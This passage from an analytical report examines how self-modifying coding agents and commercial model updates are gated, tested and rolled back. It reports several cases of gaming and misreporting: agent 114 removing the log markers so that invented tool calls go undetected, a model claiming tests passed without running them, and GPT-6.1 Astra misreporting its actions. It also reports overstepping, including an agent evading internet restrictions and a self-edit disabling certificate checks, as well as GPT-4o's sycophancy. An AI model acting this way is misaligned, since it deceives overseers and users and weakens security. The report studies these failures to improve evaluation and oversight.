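The transfer tests are better evidence, although their results were mixed. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the starting agent and almost as many as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and the starting agent solved 19.0%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. It solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent, and with either Claude model it beat the starting agent on Polyglot by only about one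 point.

The paper does not report negative flips, so readers can't tell how many previously solved tasks the agent failed after each edit. It does report a much cruder kind of loss. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, so nearly half of the self-edits removed an ability basic to the job.

### Runs without an archive or without self-modification

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three altered versions.

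| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in the last row has almost no gate, because it adopts any candidate that can still edit code. If it adopts a bad edit, all later edits build on it. This version gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot.

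Always building on the highest scorer, which is close to using a greedy gate, worked much better, but still not as well as the archive. In the full system's SWE-bench run, the winner's line of descent included two agents, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A greedy gate would have rejected both agents and lost all their descendants.

That is a reason to keep weak candidates for further search, but not to use them for real tasks. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, separate these two decisions. Archiving a candidate preserves it as material for later edits, while adopting it means using it for real tasks. A developer could archive candidates under lenient criteria and still apply strict criteria before adopting any of them.

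The version in which the starting agent makes every edit tests whether the system became better at improving itself. If the evolved agents were no better at editing than the starting agent, using it for every edit should not change the score. The score was about ten points lower on both benchmarks, which suggests that some of the improvement carried over to later edits.

The evidence for this is still limited. On Polyglot, ten points is five tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the paper gives no standard deviation for the altered versions. The full system also used more resources. Its SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the run with a fixed editor.

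### The agent that removed the markers

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the language model. When its context became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes stopped calling tools and wrote a made-up call and result as ordinary text. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program write special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A checking function then searched for those markers in the text the model had written itself. If it found any, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent earned up to one point on a task if there was no imitation, and up to a second point if the model also used tools in all its calls. The final score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks, so the maximum was 2. The researchers hid the checking function from the agents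 and told them not to change the markers.

The run lasted 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67, and Zhang and colleagues count it as a partial but genuine solution. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool calls, then tried several remedies, such as deleting from the model's text any call that had not taken place.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent. The last edit replaced the marked log entries with a format that had no markers. The model still invented tool calls, but the checking function could no longer detect them.

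A greedy gate would have selected agent 114 over agent 96. A statistical gate would have had the same problem, because the score was wrong in the same way on every task, and adding tasks would only have increased the statistical confidence in the wrong choice.

Hiding the checking function was not enough because the function relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping both the grading scripts and the logs in read-only storage outside the agent's reach. Here, the surrounding sandbox could have recorded which tools ran, so that edits to the agent could not affect the record. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of cheating more often when agents could read the checking functions, so hiding them did help somewhat. Nothing about agent 114's score was suspicious, and they established what it had done from the change to its code.

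### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between these two abilities, which led them to build the Huxley-Gödel Machine. It chooses which agents to modify by how well their descendants perform.

Their measure, clade metaproductivity (CMP), combines the benchmark results of an agent's descendants into one figure. A clade, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley, is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks, but its descendants solve only 90 of 300 (30%). Agent B solves 40%, and its descendants solve 165 of 300 (55%). Ranking the agents by their own scores puts A first, while ranking them by CMP puts B first.

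The system estimates CMP from the descendants that exist so far. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options. For each agent, the system works out which success rates are plausible for its clade and draws one at random. The agent with the highest draw produces the next child. The range of plausible rates is wide for a clade with few results, so its agent sometimes gets a high draw and is chosen.

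Wang and colleagues report that this search found better agents than earlier methods on both SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, using fewer hours of computing. They evolved one agent on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5-mini, then ran it with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, another selection from the same parent benchmark. The agent matched the best officially checked results from human-designed agents.

A newer language model can match the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench score of 50.0% without self-modification. In the 2026 Self-Harness experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran GLM-5 in a minimal harness, and it passed 52.0% of its attempts at 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks before any edits. The comparison is rough because the two systems were tested on different selections of tasks.

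A higher task score is therefore weak evidence that a change will lead to better later changes. CMP is a more direct measure, but a gate cannot apply it to a new candidate, which has no descendants yet. The developer would first have to let the candidate produce some and test them. At the prices in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, testing ten children of one candidate on 60 SWE-bench tasks each would cost about $3,500. For a fair comparison, the developer would also have to test the incumbent's children in the same way.

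Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true CMP could behave as a Gödel machine would. The true value depends on descendants that nobody has built, so a working system can only estimate it. The estimate also has every defect of the benchmark, so an agent whose descendants were good at removing markers would have a high CMP.

### Self-Harness and its two task sets

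In Self-Harness, the model that runs inside the harness also proposes edits to it. The model sees a summary of its failures on the first of two task sets, grouped by cause, and writes several small edits that each address one kind of failure. It never sees its attempts on the second, held-out set. A gate then runs each edited harness twice on every task and rejects it if it passes fewer times than the current harness on either set.

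Zhang and colleagues tested three language models on three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and AppWorld requires an agent to work across several simulated apps. The table shows the pass rates on the held-out tasks before and after the edits.

| Benchmark | Held-out tasks | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 23.8% → 38.1% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
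| SWE-bench Verified | 33 | 34.8% → 40.9% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| AppWorld | 90 | 45.6% → 55.0% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

The final harness scored higher on both sets in all nine cases. Some of this consistency comes from the rule, which discards any edit that appears to lower a score. The size of the gain is more informative. On AppWorld, GLM-5 went from 74 passes in 180 attempts to 140, which is far too large a change to be luck, but on SWE-bench Verified it only went from 32 passes in 66 attempts to 33.

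The gate requires little evidence to accept an edit. If an edit has no effect but scores vary at random from run to run, each of the two counts is about as likely to rise as to fall, so the gate accepts the edit roughly 30% of the time. With several proposals in each round, it will often accept at least one worthless edit. When more than one edit passes, the system merges them, and the published algorithm does not test the combination before adopting it.

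Wei and colleagues object that the Self-Harness gate uses the same held-out tasks in every round, so the final score on them is no longer an independent check, even though the model never sees them. They propose drawing m fresh tasks each round and accepting a candidate only if its lead over the incumbent exceeds

√(2 ln(KT/δ)/m),

where K is the number of candidates per round, T the number of rounds and δ the permitted chance of any error. For ten rounds of four candidates with δ = 5%, a candidate would need a lead of about 80 points on 21 tasks or 39 points on 90. To accept a gain of just over five points, the gate would need about 5,300 new tasks in every round. A test designed for right-or-wrong answers could manage with fewer, but still far more than Self-Harness had.

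The edits give some idea of what the harnesses learned. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to request money from people who had not yet paid. With the original harness, MiniMax M2.5 sent requests to all seven participants. An edit made it read every page of transactions first, and it then found that four had paid and asked only the other three. Reading every page first would be useful outside the benchmark too.

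Another edit, for GLM-5, makes the agent return an empty answer when a task asks only for an action. That suits AppWorld's grader but may be of little use elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accepted edits may reflect the failure patterns of a particular benchmark.

The published results include only one evolved harness for each combination of model and benchmark, so they do not show how much the outcome varies between runs. They also report total passes but not which tasks each harness lost.

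### Gains that do not transfer

Testing on unused tasks from the same benchmark may not reveal when an edit helps only on that benchmark. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore tested evolved harnesses on different benchmarks. They compared their method with four earlier ones, keeping Claude Opus 4.8 fixed and giving each method the same starting harness and number of candidates.

For office work, the methods evolved harnesses on 120 legal tasks and performed about equally well on another 40 tasks from the same benchmark. On three other office benchmarks, the earlier methods kept little of their gains, and several scored below the harness they had started from. Testing on the 40 legal tasks alone would not have shown this difference between the methods.

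Xia and colleagues' own method restricts both the changes that can be proposed and the conditions for accepting them. Later rounds allow fewer edits per candidate, which makes it easier to see what caused a change in score. A language model reads each edit before the test and rejects any that mention specific tasks or answers. A candidate that uses more computation is accepted only if its gain is large enough to justify the extra computation.

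The gate also sets a floor relative to the best score so far. Before the run, the researchers test the unchanged harness repeatedly to measure how much its score varies by chance. If the variation is two points and the best score so far is 60%, no candidate that scores below 58% can pass. Small losses therefore cannot add up to take the measured score far below its peak.

With these restrictions, the score rose by 6.0 points on the command-line tasks used for evolution and by 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, which was not used for evolution. In engineering design, the score rose by 4.9 points on the benchmark used for evolution and by 4.3 points on a different one. Average scores rose on every benchmark that was not used for evolution.

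In experiments on SWE-bench Lite, Shah and Kathrotia also found that editing the harness one component at a time behind a gate worked better than rewriting all of it, and used far fewer tokens. They cite audits showing that human developers have similar trouble with harnesses. Across dozens of releases, manual tuning often stalled or broke tasks that had worked before.

### Winners that are worse than their starting point

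The agent that wins an evolutionary run is not always better than the agent that started it, even on the same benchmark. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) compares 16 such winners with their starting harnesses, half on a banking benchmark and half on Terminal-Bench 2. Each agent ran the whole benchmark eight times, for a total of 14,880 task attempts. The paper measures reliability (how consistently an agent succeeds) and coverage (the range of tasks it can solve).

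| Change from the starting harness | Number of winners |
|---|---|
| Both measures improved | 8 |
| One improved and the other got worse | 4 |
| Reliability improved, coverage stayed the same | 1 |
| Both got worse | 3 |

Only half of the winners improved on both measures. The three that got worse on both had probably won through luck or through a selection score that measured something else. Each combination of method, harness and benchmark had only one evolutionary run, so the proportions are rough. The study is still more informative than a single pass over the tasks, because one pass cannot distinguish an agent that always solves half the tasks from one that solves each task half the time.

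### Faults that later versions inherit

A self-modification can also do harm that the benchmark does not measure, as in the memory experiment by Shao and colleagues, and later versions can inherit the fault. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) that followed such a fault through several generations of the Hyperagents system.

Roesner and Kohno added tasks that involved self-signed certificates. A certificate lets a program confirm which server it has reached over an encrypted connection, but no outside authority vouches for a self-signed one, so it normally fails the check. In response, the part of the system that writes modifications added a permanent instruction to skip the check. This helped with the added tasks, but in ordinary use it would let an attacker impersonate a server.

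Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks that were not used in the evolution. Further evolution on a clean benchmark did not remove the problem. Skipping the check rarely makes a program fail an ordinary test, so a gate based only on task scores does not favor versions without the instruction. To catch the problem, the developer would have to run a separate security test on every candidate or have someone read the accumulated instructions.

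## What updates to deployed models have shown

OpenAI and Anthropic check each new version of their commercial language models with benchmarks, safety tests, trials by their own staff and a first release to a small group of users. Some bad updates have passed all of these checks. People made most of the changes, but like a self-modifying system, they had to decide whether each change was an improvement.

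The companies' accounts can show that a check missed a fault, but not how often this happens. There is no control group, because nobody ran the same service without the update over the same weeks. Most explanations of what went wrong come from the companies themselves, which have more reason to explain a failure that users noticed than an update that went well. The accounts also omit failures that nobody noticed.

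Updates also remove many faults. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis of 50 strange behaviours that researchers had reported in language models between late 2022 and late 2025. The analysts gave the original prompts to 20 models released from mid-2024 onwards and found that nearly half of the behaviours had mostly disappeared. Three had become stronger, including a tendency to approve of whatever the user prefers. The analysis has not been peer reviewed. Developers may have fixed some of these behaviours because they were well known, so the result is weak evidence about whether updates remove faults that nobody has described.

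### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the problem before release.

The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour.

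- Offline evaluations: the results generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- A/B tests, in which a small number of users received the new version: these users seemed to like it.
- Expert testers: some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy was not among the problems they explicitly flagged.

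OpenAI launched the update because users responded positively, and later said that launching it was the wrong decision. A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would still have measured approval, which flattery can raise.

The testers' unease was the only warning. But OpenAI did not say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so we don't know how many harmless updates it would have held back by always heeding such warnings. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over issues such as deception or personality problems, even when the A/B tests look good.

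### Faults outside the weights

In August and early September 2025, three faults worsened the answers of Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces all three to the software and settings that run the models, rather than to new weights.

- Routing: from 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change to the way the company balanced traffic, it reached 16% in the worst hour.
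- Corrupted output: from 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word.
- Token selection: new code exposed a fault in a compiler, which made a fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong ones. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault, and engineers removed it because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

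Anthropic's benchmarks did not show the drop in quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A corrupted token therefore may not change the final score. The evaluations were also noisy, and even if every misrouted request had failed outright, the average score would at first have fallen by only 0.8 points.

Some users were much worse off than the average suggests, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic has promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems to catch such errors. A test that bypasses the faulty router cannot detect misrouting, however many tasks it contains. A formal proof about the model's weights would not have covered any of the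 three faults either.

A similar episode followed in the spring of 2026, this time in the harness around Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company made three separate changes.

The first change lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten users' wait. Internal tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence, which Anthropic judged acceptable for the gain in speed, but users disagreed. The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so the agent lost the record of why it had acted as it did. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it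 harder to reproduce.

The third change told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and its final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had found no loss in performance. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. One score among many can fall by chance, but this one fell for two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. If the drop was three percentage points and the two prompts led to different outcomes on 10% of tasks, a paired test would need about 680 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Running that many is practical, but they would have to be the kind of task on which the change lowers performance.

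### Losses that the tests did find

In September 2026, OpenAI rejected a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of results from internal tests. The model was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. But it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it more often went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model.

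The gate for preserved properties worked as intended here, since a gate based on capability alone would have accepted the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and stopping it from giving up when a task gets hard. Nobody can check how much harm the decision prevented, because the public never used the model.

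A company can also accept a loss that its tests reveal. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), citing OpenAI's safety document, reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures. Its scores also fell on OpenAI's health tests.

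| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The standard error of the new version's score on the mental health test is about 0.97 points. If the old score is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the fall is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

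The new version still made fewer factual errors than the August 2026 model. Based on factual errors, a gate would have accepted the new version if it compared it with the August model, but rejected it if it compared it with the incumbent. The Baseline and Reset policies for medical software also differed in which earlier version they used for comparison.

### How many correct answers an update breaks

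Incidents become public when many users notice them. Studies of negative flips, where a model answers correctly before an update and incorrectly after it, also count errors that nobody would report.

In August 2026, Sheng and Lu published a study of five updates within families of open models with seven to nine billion weights. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the older models had solved between 43 and 125 problems. Each updated model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% of them. On MBPP, a larger set of programming problems, each updated model failed at least 5.7% of the problems its predecessor had solved.

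*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* covers newer commercial models. It had successive versions grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, using the same prompt, and compared their grades with those of human assessors. The table shows how often each model exactly matched the human grade on two datasets, and how many correct grades the newer version lost across both datasets combined.

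| Update | Agreement, 2019 data | Agreement, 2020 data | Correct grades lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% → 46.7% | 51.6% → 51.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% → 54.1% | 58.8% → 62.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23.0% → 35.9% | 23.8% → 40.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 58.1% → 42.8% | 59.5% → 48.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 60.3% → 38.7% | 28.0% |

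The paper describes the last column as a share of the grades that the older model got right, but it must be a share of all grades. Losing 28% of GPT-4o mini's correct grades could have lowered agreement by at most 17 points, yet GPT-5 mini's agreement was more than 20 points lower on both datasets. GPT-5 mini actually lost nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o mini got right. Measured the same way, the 5.7% for Gemini Flash Lite becomes about 11%.

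GPT-5 mini was a newer and generally stronger model, so these losses probably reflect a poor match between the model and the prompt rather than a lack of ability. With a second prompt, which breaks the judgement into a series of questions, the same update lost 11.5% of grades and average agreement rose slightly. For the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, however, the second prompt raised losses from 4.8% to 11.5%, so the flip rate depends on the harness as well as the model.

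Some flips may be noise, because commercial services can give different outputs for the same input even when the model always chooses its most probable token. The researchers ran each Gemini Flash model three times, and average agreement varied by less than 0.1 points, but individual grades could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out. Such noise would matter most for the smallest rate in the table, 2.3%.

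### Fewer flips or higher accuracy

Some training methods aim for few negative flips as well as higher accuracy. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes one approach as maximizing the new model's accuracy while keeping its flip rate at zero or below a fixed limit. In practice, researchers replace the hard limit with a term that rewards the new model for imitating the old one. This lowers the flip rate but doesn't guarantee that it meets the limit.

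Yan and colleagues used a penalty of this kind on image classifiers, and it removed most of the flips with little loss of accuracy. In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues published MUSCLE, which applies the idea to language models. It trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make the new version more compatible with the old one.

Another option is to keep both versions running and choose which answer to use for each request. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest to the old model. They estimated the risk either from the new model's confidence or from how differently the two versions rated the same text. The better signal depended on the update. On one set of mathematics problems, the new model's confidence caught 40% of the flips and comparing the versions caught 27%. On HumanEval, for an update of Google's Gemma model, confidence caught none and the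 comparison caught 29%.

Among the examples that Sheng and Lu highlight, only the Gemma case produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. On 164 problems, that means the old model corrected about five of the new model's errors and spoiled about two of its correct answers. If each of those seven changes had been equally likely to help or hurt, a result at least that good would occur 23% of the time. Sheng and Lu also chose the signal after seeing the results, and they present the method only as a proof of concept. The other cases show the method's drawback, which is that the new model would have answered most of the risky-looking requests at least as well as the old one.

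### When the benchmark is wrong

All these rates are accurate only if the grader is right. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of Python bugs used in the Darwin Gödel Machine and Self-Harness experiments. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

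Both faults can make a paired comparison misleading. The gate may record a loss when the candidate repairs a bug correctly but in a way the tests do not allow for, and it records a win when the candidate reproduces the original repair from its training data.

How cheating is counted can matter even more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours if tasks completed by cheating count as failures, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. Anyone using this measure as a gate would have to decide how to count cheating before seeing the results, and would need a reliable way to detect it.

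### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

Developers who cannot rule out a bad update can limit how many people it reaches and how long it lasts. In a staged release, the developer first gives the candidate to a small share of users and monitors their experience. The developer then increases the share if nothing goes wrong, or restores the incumbent (a rollback) if something does.

Suppose that an update makes one conversation in 10,000 harmful in a service that handles 100 million conversations a day. Releasing it to everyone for five days would cause about 50,000 harmful conversations, compared with about 500 if it went to only 1% of users. The limited release prevents the additional harm only if someone notices the problem during those five days. If users report only one harmful conversation in 1,000, the developer will receive an average of one report every ten days from the 1% group,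 and will probably extend the release to everyone.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic give some idea of how long bad updates last.

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 |
| Claude: routing | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5: token selection | 25 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 10 |
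| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code: cleared reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code: length limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The full rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, and OpenAI had reduced the problem the night before by changing the system prompt. Noticing a fault and finding its cause can take much longer. In both Anthropic episodes, the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

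Complaints are a poor measure of quality because people's expectations change. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes a study of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. A developer who saw complaints rise at that rate after an update could easily blame the update even if it had not made the model worse.

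A staged release can solve this problem if the developer assigns users to the two versions at random, which provides the control group that the public record lacks. Expectations then rise equally in both groups, so a difference in complaints points to the update. But the developer can still choose the wrong measure, as with the GPT-4o update, which had favourable A/B tests.

Rollback cannot undo harm already done. Infobae cites a Reddit user who said that ChatGPT, during the sycophantic period, had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave ChatGPT's user count as 500 million people a week, so even a rare effect could reach many people within five days. Monitoring also fails when the harm leaves no visible trace, as with the inherited instruction to skip certificate checks.

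Even a response within hours may be too slow for systems that act on their own. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If an agent has already sent data to an outside server or changed another company's files, restoring its earlier weights does not undo those actions.

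A rollback also causes negative flips, because it removes whatever the update had improved. In the study of relevance grades, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 caused negative flips in 6.7% of grades, while moving back caused them in 21.8%. A developer can avoid some of these flips by reversing only the change that caused the fault, but first has to identify that change. Each of the changes to GPT-4o had looked harmless when OpenAI tested it separately.
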